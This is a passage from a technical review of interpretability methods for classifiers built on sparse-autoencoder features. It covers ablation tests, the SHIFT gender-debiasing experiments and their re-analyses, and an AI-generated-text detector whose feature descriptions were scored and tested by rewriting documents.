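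$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier signal. In 52 of the 68, $\gamma$ was negative, so the later part worked against the signal. (They had selected these directions for their links to words about truth, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.)

Suppose a feature adds 3 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the feature also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 1.5. This is a false negative if the ablation is meant to measure the feature's direct contribution, which it understates. But it correctly measures how far the score would move without the feature, which is what premise 3 is about.

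Some null results have more mundane causes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which an intervention had an effect of exactly 0.0. The feature's direction was opposite to that of the property it matched, so activating the feature pushed the output below zero, and the network sets negative outputs to zero.

### How ablation can overstate it

Later layers learned from the activations that normally occur. An intervention can produce activations they have never received, and their response then reveals little about how the classifier handles ordinary texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens across a wide range of methods, and mentions experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Some of these departures are harmless. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*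 (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations between inputs can change an output through a pathway that is normally dormant, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is.

Removing a feature can also damage unrelated processing in the model, as with the features that Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations. Matched controls catch some of this damage, as does checking outputs that the feature should not affect. If removing a "match statistics" feature lowers the sports score but also ruins the classifier's ability to tell politics from science, the feature's effect is not specific to sport.

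### Four tests for three links

Ablation, like the arithmetic of a linear classifier, does not use the descriptions. The expression $\mathbf{x} - z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ includes the feature's activation and direction but not its description. Ablation therefore tests the feature and not its description, and can establish premise 3 even if the description is completely wrong.

To test the words, a researcher has to change what they name, which means editing the input. Together with ablation, this gives four tests.

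| What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the feature | Output | Feature to output |
| Edits the concept out of the input | The feature's activation | Concept to feature |
| Edits the concept out of the input | Output | Concept to output |
| Edits the concept out but holds the feature at its original activation | Output | Whether the effect runs through this feature |

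Suppose a linear classifier gives an article a sports score of 1.5. One feature, described as "statistics from a match", has a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2.0. A researcher rewrites the article without its match statistics.

- Removing the feature from the original article lowers the score by 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6.
- On the rewritten article, the feature's activation is 1.0.
- The rewritten article's score is 0.5, which is 1.0 lower than the original.
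- With the feature held at 2.0, the rewritten article's score is 0.8, which is only 0.7 lower.

The edit therefore lowers the score by 1.0, and the named feature accounts for 0.3 of that. If the edit changed nothing else important, the classifier responds to match statistics, but mostly through other features. Only half of the named feature's ablation effect of 0.6 comes from match statistics, because the feature still fires at 1.0 when they are gone.

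The remaining 0.7 could come from other features for match statistics, as happens when an SAE splits a concept. It could also come from side effects of the edit, such as a shorter text with fewer digits. A second rewrite that shortens the article by as much but keeps the statistics would help separate these explanations. If that lowered the score by 0.2, about 0.8 of the original drop could be attributed to the statistics.

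The tests can also disagree outright. If removing a feature changes the output but editing the described concept in the input leaves the feature's activation unchanged, the classifier depends on the feature but the description is wrong. If the edit lowers both the feature's activation and the score, but the score falls just as far when the feature is held fixed, the change in the feature did not cause the drop in the score.

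In a deeper network, a researcher can hold a feature fixed by adding $(z_i - z_i')\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the edited text's activations, where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the feature's activations on the original and edited texts. This is easiest when the edit replaces words one for one, so that the tokens still line up.

The share of an edit's effect that a feature carries may depend on how it is measured. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two features, and an edit to the text lowers both from 1 to 0, so the output falls by 1. Holding the first feature at 1 during the edit keeps the output at 1, which suggests that the feature carries the whole effect. But lowering only that feature in the original text also leaves the output at 1, which suggests that it carries none of the effect. Researchers should report both numbers when they differ.

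### Suppressing features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran versions of three of the four tests on a classifier that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a layer that divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, then chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma described each feature by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly.

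For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches with the highest activations and either blurred part of the image or suppressed the feature. The table shows averages over the eight features.

| Change | Drop in the feature's activation | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 1.58 | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 0.29 | 1.07 | 4.5% |
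| Suppress the feature at one position | not reported | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | not reported | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all 49 positions | not reported | 0.000 | 0% |

The features point to regions that matter, but suppressing any one of them barely changes the classifier's output. Sharma didn't blur the image while holding the feature fixed, but the table allows a rough estimate of how much of the blur's effect went through the feature. Suppressing a feature everywhere removes all it can contribute. If contributions are roughly additive this close to the output, at most about 2% of the blur's effect (0.098 of 4.50) went through the feature.

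The blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions and removes whatever else is there besides the landing gear, so the drop of 4.50 is not due to the landing gear alone. The random-feature control is weak because a randomly chosen feature may well be inactive on the image. The classifier was already very confident on most of these images, so a small drop in score could hardly have changed its classification. The change in score is therefore more informative than whether the classification changed, and it was small but not zero. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many features and positions, and suggests removing groups of related features next.

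### Swapping activations between prompts

In the second half of their 2023 study, Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons help to find the neurons that the model uses. They built tasks that depend on one concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then performed what they call an interchange intervention, replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another prompt, such as the same sentence with the year 2000. If the neuron represented the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Unlike ablation, this method checks for a particular new answer, so merely disrupting the model doesn't count as success.

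For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways: by the scores of the GPT-4 descriptions, by how well activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random. They swapped the top 1% of neurons, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. On most tasks, the neurons picked by description changed the answers about as often as random ones. Descriptions did better than chance only for numbers, and even there the ranking by activations did far better.

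These results partly reflect the limits of single neurons rather than of their descriptions. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough, so even a perfectly described neuron would have failed alone. The activation ranking also had an advantage because it used the test prompts. But the comparison with random neurons was fair, and it showed that the descriptions were little help in choosing which neurons to change.

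### Describing what a feature does

If a description of what activates a feature does not predict the feature's effects, researchers can write a second description based on those effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation. The feature had no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

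They score descriptions of effects by letting the model write text with and without the intervention and measuring how much more probable a second language model finds the description after reading the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

If the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the score is $\ln 10$, about 2.3. A strong enough intervention can force the model to repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same intervention strength, which they measure by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

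Descriptions of trained features had higher intervention scores than descriptions of random features or descriptions assigned at random. These scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the ordinary descriptions, so features that were harder to describe by what activates them were, on average, slightly easier to describe by what they do. A good intervention score therefore supports the description of what a feature does, but does not test the description of what activates it.

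Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use two methods that need less computation. One multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into word scores, and gives the explainer the words with the highest and lowest results. The other amplifies the feature on a few prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. To test a description, they had a language model pick which of three sets of texts the original model had written with that feature amplified. For one group of Gemma 2 features, it picked correctly 49% of the time with ordinary descriptions and 55% to 57% with the new ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The ordinary descriptions were better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining both kinds gave the best results overall.

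A feature may need both kinds of description. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features and found them similar for 41. For another 46, the descriptions covered complementary aspects or one was a more general version of the other, and for 13 there was no clear relation. The researchers included only descriptions that passed both their tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

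Liu and Deng classify features from the model weights alone. By their criteria, which partly depend on a chosen threshold, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They removed 100 such features per layer and measured how much the score of each feature's top word changed. The change was larger than for the matched control in 88% to 100% of pairs, with medians of 0.8 to 7.1 compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. They also found features that mainly change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, an effect that a list of promoted words would not show.

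Liu and Deng note that this kind of removal tests how a feature affects the model's output and isn't the right test for what activates the feature. In a classifier, that effect has to be measured on the output that determines the decision. A feature that promotes words about war may have no effect on a mortgage decision, which depends only on the scores of the approval and denial tokens. If the classifier is trained on features, the words that a feature would promote in the language model don't affect the decision.

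One description of an effect does not necessarily hold for every text. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and rarely found that it pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying a word from the prompt affected different words depending on what the prompt contained. An average over many texts can hide this variation, so a claim about the classifier's verdict on one person's text needs an ablation on that text.

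### Whether better-described features steer better

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to push what it writes toward a concept. If descriptions captured what features do, SAEs with better descriptions should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test this. They measured interpretability with a detection score, and they measured steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instructions and was fluent.

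The SAEs' rankings by description quality and by steering performance agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.30. The SAE with better descriptions was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and seemed to vanish among those with hundreds of features active at once.

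Wang and colleagues then kept only the features whose amplification most changed how confident the model was in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. They found no correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement from this selection (−0.07), and concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features.

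That conclusion goes further than the data. They correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the steering score after selection. An SAE that steers well before selection has less room to improve in percentage terms, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher. They also compared averages over whole SAEs, so the results don't show whether features with better descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE.

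## Removing features by their descriptions to correct a classifier

Ablating a feature doesn't by itself test its description, but a researcher can test descriptions by using them to choose which features to ablate. Suppose a classifier is meant to sort biographies by profession but relies on gender. The researcher looks at what each of its important features responds to and removes the ones that seem irrelevant to profession. If those judgements are right, the classifier should get better at recognising professions and stop relying on gender, even on biographies that weren't used to choose the features. If they are wrong, the removal will destroy evidence about profession or leave the bias in place.

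### The SHIFT experiment

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

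The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its input was the activations of the second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of a biography. Marks and colleagues had SAEs at many points in the network and used gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss on the training biographies. Sixty-seven features passed their threshold.

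They then inspected all 67 features themselves. For each one, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of these fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that fires on "RN" and "nurse".

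People made all of these judgements, and no language model wrote a description. The experiment therefore tests whether people can tell what features mean, and it provides only indirect evidence about automated descriptions. The judges also designed the experiment, so they presumably knew that gender was the bias to look for.

The table gives results on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means the verdicts are uncorrelated with gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

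| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with the probe refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

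Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also give the average accuracy for two pairs of groups. If $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is gender accuracy, the average is $P+G-\tfrac12$ for male professors and female nurses, and $P-G+\tfrac12$ for female professors and male nurses. Removing the 55 features lowered the first average from 99.3% to 92.5% and raised the second from 24.5% to 84.5%, as expected if those features carried information about gender.

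As a further test, Marks and colleagues retrained the probe on the same male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still set to zero. Gender still predicted every label, so the new probe could have learned to rely on it again if much usable information about gender had remained. Its gender accuracy was only 52.0%.

Human judgement did as well as a selection made with gender labels, in which Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. This result is less impressive than it looks, because both selections took 55 features from the same 67 and so share at least 43. Removing 55 features chosen at random from the SAEs left profession accuracy at 61.8%, but most of those features were probably inactive on the biographies. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would be a more informative control, because it would show how much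 the human judgements added to the gradient-based selection.

These features were also unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features.

### A language model as the judge

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to turn SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. They first rank features by their effect on the biased probe,

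$$I = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}),$$

which is the feature's weight in the probe times the difference between its average activations on the two classes. For each top feature, the judge gets five activating passages and five tokens that the feature promotes. It rates how closely the feature is related to each concept, such as "gender" or "nurse", from 0 to 4. The software then removes the features that the judge considers unrelated to profession. The judge writes no reusable description, only a short summary before each rating.

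Karvonen and colleagues compared the judge with their own labels on 60 examples, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 60%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean agreement on about 78% of cases. The researchers had adjusted the prompt after looking at disagreements, so agreement on new features may be lower. The judge also tended to miss real connections, so they counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

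They score each SAE by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

The three terms are the profession accuracies of the probe after ablation, the original probe, and a probe trained without the bias. Before refitting, the human-judged SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

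Karvonen and colleagues also ran the test without the judge, choosing features by their effect on a second probe trained to predict gender. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. They conclude that the version without the judge, which takes fewer resources to run, is a good proxy for the version with it. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank SAEs.

The correlation doesn't show how much the judge's ratings contributed. Suppose three SAEs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 without a judge and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with one. The correlation is 1, although the judge added 0.3 to every score. It would also be 1 if the judge changed nothing because it approved every feature on the list. The version without a judge also uses gender labels, which supply much of the information that the judge would otherwise have to get from the passages. Shuffling the judge's ratings among the features would measure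 their contribution directly, just as Chen shuffled descriptions to test fuzzing scores.

When labels are available, nobody needs to read the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with SAEs specialised for the biographies and selected features by their effect on gender accuracy instead of by human judgement. Profession accuracy was 90.2% and worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, better than human-judged SHIFT without refitting. But the paper selected the features using the balanced test set, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

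Results also depend heavily on the SAE, so a failed correction doesn't show that the judgements about features were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy with one SAE of a newer design, applied to a single layer, compared with 88% for the 16 SAEs in the original set-up. But in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) removed the 20 features most relevant to gender and achieved at most 7% of the possible improvement on any of four pairs of professions. They used the same language model, but trained their SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion for Marks and colleagues' SAEs. They suspect that in the variant that combined several SAEs trained from different seeds, more than 20 similar features carried gender, so removing 20 left the rest in place.

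When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 2B with male professors and female nurses, the probes mostly learned profession, so the gender bias was weaker than the training data would suggest. They reversed the task, removing profession-related features to improve gender classification. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% and profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The method can shift a classifier toward either gender or profession, which is some evidence that it removes the intended information and doesn't help only by damaging the probe.

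### Testing related classes

SHIFT needs a dataset in which two properties coincide, so Karvonen and colleagues devised a second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any set of related classes. They train one probe per class, remove the features that contribute most to one probe, and measure the accuracy of every probe. The score is high if the targeted probe becomes much less accurate and the others hardly change.

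For example, suppose that removing the "nurse" features lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe from 95% to 60%, but that of the surgeon probe only from 93% to 90%. The features are then fairly specific to nurses. If the surgeon probe's accuracy had also fallen by 30 points, the features would have been about medicine in general, and "nurse" would have been too narrow a description.

TPP can use the same language-model judge, and scores with and without it correlated at 0.88. Without the judge, though, an SAE with random weights did fairly well on Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having about 9,000 features active at once, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation vector. That many active features can single out almost any class, whether or not they mean anything. A good TPP score without a judge is therefore not evidence that the features match human concepts.

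### How much a few gendered words explain

Marks and colleagues note that many of their 67 features detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an AI safety forum, examined how much of the improvement comes from such features. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the SAE on the embeddings, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on its context, so these features can respond only to individual tokens.

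| Features removed | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Removing the ten embedding features alone produces 89% of the gain in profession accuracy. Removing only the other 45 also produces most of it, so the two removals largely have the same effect. Later gender features probably get much of their information from the embeddings, so removing the word "she" there also turns off many of them.

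The post also describes a method that doesn't use SAEs. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trains a probe on the first layer, still using only male professors and female nurses. Profession accuracy was 93.7%, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with refitting. At the layer used for SHIFT, however, word deletion reached only 86.5%.

This fits an older result from *Null It Out* (2020), which removed gender from a classifier that used only the words in a biography, not their order. The seven words most affected were "ms.", "mr.", "his", "her", "he", "she" and "mrs.".

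The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A reply to the post accepts this. According to the reply, SHIFT worked as intended, because the ablations removed enough information that the probe could not relearn the bias, but it did not beat the simple alternative of deleting words and might fail wherever that fails. The reply adds that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to expose a bias nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing which words to delete.

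For feature descriptions, the re-analysis mainly shows that the judgements were easy. A person who sees a feature fire on "she" and connects it with gender would almost certainly be right. Success with such features is little evidence about descriptions like "reasoning" or "expressions of doubt", where it may be easy to mistake a cue for the concept.

### CircuitLasso and larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the biography experiment on three language models, with a faster way to find important features. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages the SAE features of one layer over each biography and trains a linear classifier on them with an L1 penalty. The researchers ranked features by the size of their weights, selected the gender-related ones by hand, and set them to zero. Because the features are this classifier's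 direct inputs, the method doesn't need gradients to estimate their effects.

The table compares profession accuracy on balanced data. The keyword method, which uses no SAE, measures how similar a biography's activations are to those of 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on the similarities.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
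| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Keywords | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

The SHIFT result thus holds with a different way of finding features and in a model more than 100 times as large. CircuitLasso was also about seven to eight times faster than SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading features. But on the largest model, the keyword method comes within about two points of refitted CircuitLasso, so picking features by hand adds little accuracy there.

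Without refitting, both feature-based methods did poorly on the Gemma models. On Gemma 2 2B, SHIFT reduced gender accuracy from 79.5% to 51.6%, as intended, but raised profession accuracy by only about three points. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to 74%.

One possible reason is that removing features shifts the classifier's threshold. Suppose the gender features add 4 to the "nurse" score for women and nothing for men, and the bias term is −2. With those features at zero, every biography starts at −2, and the classifier labels a nurse whose other features add only 1.5 as a professor. Refitting the bias term would correct this without bringing gender back. Some of the removed features may also have carried evidence about profession, which the refitted probe then drew from other features. In that case, some of the judgements about which features to remove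 were wrong, and refitting hid the mistake.

### Errors that a successful correction can hide

The ten embedding features produce nearly all of the gain on Pythia-70M, so many judgements about the other 45 could be wrong with little effect on the result. The test would reveal a serious mistake about an important profession feature, but not a mistake about a feature that matters little or that others can replace.

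The judgements are also coarse. A feature that fires on "she" might be described as "female pronouns", "women's careers" or "text about families", and a judge would remove it in all three cases. The correction would work equally well each time, but each description would give a different account of what in a female professor's biography had led the original classifier to call her a nurse.

Finally, gender is a bias with an obvious name, so the judges could look for it. The forum post suggests harder cases, such as a reward model, a classifier-like network that rates a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model may reward flattery as well as correctness, and no short list of words separates the two.

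Other biases may also respond differently to ablation. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed SAE features from Gemma 2 9B to reduce demographic stereotypes. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. On tasks about education levels, removing features chosen the same way increased overall bias.

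## An AI-text detector built from described features

When Marks and colleagues removed gender features from a classifier of biographies, the judges knew which bias to look for. Someone auditing a detector of machine-written text usually has no specific bias in mind and must rely on the feature descriptions. The most complete attempt to make such an audit possible is the detector that Dugan and colleagues presented in October 2026. They scored the descriptions, discarded badly described features before training the classifier, and had a language model rewrite documents to check whether the described traits affect the classification.

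### Building the detector

They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to separate human from machine text, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations at each of four layers, for 65,536 features in all.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a description of at most 20 words for each feature. It worked from ten short passages taken from across the range of documents sorted by the feature's highest activation, including some where the feature is inactive. The same model then received the description and 50 passages with certain tokens marked, and predicted which of five groups each passage came from, ranging from inactive to strongest activation. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups. Only features scoring above 0.7 could enter the final classifier, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

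The threshold is less strict than it may seem. Suppose each group supplies ten passages, and a description lets the scorer tell firing from silence perfectly but gives no clue about strength. If the true groups are numbered 0 to 4 and the guesses are 0 or 1, their covariance is 0.4 and their variances are 2 and 0.16. The correlation is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.16}} \approx 0.707,$$

which is just enough to pass. Many features seem to pass in this way. Of 124 features in one of the paper's tests, 44 scored between 0.700 and 0.707. Their descriptions may tell a reader that a feature contributes to the score, but not how much, although the contribution depends on strength. Since scores vary from one draw of passages to the next, some of these features would probably fail a second scoring.

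In the version trained on peer reviews by GPT-4o, 11,451 of the 65,536 features passed. A typical review activates about 50 of the features that have a weight in the classifier, few enough for an auditor to read.

### Accuracy with and without the filter

For general text, the training data were about 610,000 documents written by people and by 39 language models. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on held-out documents of the same kinds and on three collections that differ from the training data. Dugan and colleagues also built classifiers from the features of the Gemma model before any fine-tuning. They took these features from either public SAEs or SAEs they had trained further on the detection texts.

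| Classifier | Same kinds of text | New collection 1 | New collection 2 | New collection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Its features, no filter | 97.5 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| Its features, filtered | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs, no filter | 92.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs, filtered | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
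| Ordinary Gemma, public SAEs, no filter | 91.4 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Gemma, public SAEs, filtered | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Counts of grammatical and stylistic traits | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The filter usually lowers F1 only slightly, though with public SAEs it lowers it by eight points on the second new collection. The F1 scores also don't show a loss that matters when a false accusation does serious harm. If each classifier is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the neural detector catches 74.9% of the machine texts in the third new collection, while the filtered classifier built from its features catches 64.5%.

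The filter lowered performance only slightly, so a classifier can be made readable without losing much. The small drop also means that the discarded features carried little information that the remaining ones lacked. The neural detector may therefore rely on features that nobody could describe, while the new classifier gets the same information from features that Gemini could describe.

Every classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained had an F1 score above 99% on peer reviews by the language model it was trained to detect, including the one that only counts grammatical and stylistic traits. They took this as a sign that the dataset contains giveaways, and used their features to look for them.

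### Rewriting a document to remove one trait

To test whether the described traits affect the classifier's verdict, Dugan and colleagues took 500 human and 500 machine documents from each dataset and sampled up to 50 active features per document. For each feature, they had Gemini rewrite the document to remove only the described trait. They compared the average change in the classifier's score from these rewrites with the feature's importance, which is the average change in score when the feature is set to zero.

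In the table, a shift of 1 means that a feature's activation changed by as much as its typical value. Every column except the first correlation column describes filtered classifiers.

| Text and source of features | Rank correlation, no filter | Rank correlation, filtered | Same direction | Shift in target feature | Average shift in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, fine-tuned detector | 0.69 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 0.14 |
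| Reviews, ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.74 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Reviews, ordinary Gemma, public SAEs | 0.76 | 0.81 | 89% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| General text, fine-tuned detector | 0.54 | 0.62 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| General text, ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.52 | 0.54 | 81% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| General text, ordinary Gemma, public SAEs | 0.36 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The filter raised the correlation in all six cases, although with public SAEs it slightly lowered the share of features that moved the score in the expected direction. Within one filtered classifier, the correlation also rose with the description score, from 0.78 in the lowest quarter of features to 0.87 in the highest. An edit's effect thus seems easier to predict from a better description. The results on general text are much weaker, with 60% agreement on direction, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Dugan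 and colleagues explain that many of the common features in general text respond to punctuation and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

The correlation of 0.80 on reviews sounds like good agreement about the size of each effect, but the direction alone can produce most of it. Suppose a share $p$ of the features push toward "machine" and the rest toward "human". If every rewrite moves the score in the right direction but by a random amount, the rank correlation is about

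$$3p(1-p),$$

which is 0.75 when the two groups are equally large. The test is therefore strong evidence that the rewrites of reviews moved the score the right way, and much weaker evidence about how far each trait moves it. Dugan and colleagues say that for a faithful system the two changes should be exactly equal, but a rank correlation can't test that.

Some individual results differ greatly. A positive number in the next table means that the trait counts toward "machine" and removing it lowers the score.

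| Text | Trait to remove | Effect of zeroing the feature | Effect of the rewrite | Shift in target feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | The word "paper" | −0.219 | −0.229 | 1.04 |
| Reviews | Capital letter at the start of a sentence | −0.018 | −0.330 | 0.95 |
| General text | Full stops and apostrophes | +0.374 | −0.122 | 0.01 |
| General text | Capitalised words | +0.229 | +1.60 | 0.77 |

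Because the classifier is linear, anyone can split the effect of a rewrite exactly. If $a_i$ is a feature's activation before the rewrite and $a_i'$ its activation afterwards, the score falls by

$$w_i(a_i - a_i') + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j(a_j - a_j').$$

Only the first term comes from the targeted feature. In the capital-letter example, completely removing the feature changes the score by only 0.018, so nearly all of the 0.330 must come from other features. Small average shifts in other features can add up. With about 50 features active on a review, 49 shifts of 0.14 total nearly 7, compared with 0.74 for the target. Many of these shifts may cancel out, and reporting the two terms separately would show whether they do. It would also supply the missing test of the four that separate a feature's effect from a concept's, which is to edit the text while holding the feature fixed.

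The experiment also lacks a control rewrite, in which Gemini removes a trait the classifier ignores. In reviews, Gemini most often targeted six of the fine-tuned detector's features. Its rewrites for those six moved the score about three times as far in total as zeroing the features did, always toward "machine". Gemini's own wording may have made the reviews look more machine-written. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on general text the rewrites for the corresponding six features moved the score toward "human", also usually by more than expected.

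Gemini wrote the descriptions, scored them and carried out the rewrites. If it interprets a vague phrase such as "conversational filler" differently from a human reader, it will do so at every step, and the results will look better than a human reader's understanding would justify. Gemini also had more information when rewriting than when scoring, because the rewriting instructions included sample phrases and a longer description. Using a second model or a few human editors, given only the short description, would make the test fairer.

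In a separate test on whole documents, rewrites guided by a document's strongest features usually changed the verdict far more often than general rewrites did. This suggests that the feature lists are fairly complete but, as Dugan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prove it.

### What the detector responds to

The published feature lists come from a stricter version of the classifier, with a threshold of 0.85, so they look better than a typical list from the 0.7 version would. In the 0.7 version, the median score in the test with 124 features was about 0.72.

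The next table lists some of the strongest features for peer reviews and the number of reviews on which each fires. Humans, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote about 106,000 of the reviews.

| Description, shortened | Pushes toward | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more details or clarification | GPT-4o | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| Academic review feedback or peer review decisions | GPT-4o | 229 | 96,612 |
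| Double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

Most of these descriptions concern a word or a punctuation mark. They may well be accurate, and the classifier certainly depends on the features. But when it labels a text "machine" because of a square bracket, a reviewer learns nothing about the quality or origin of the argument.

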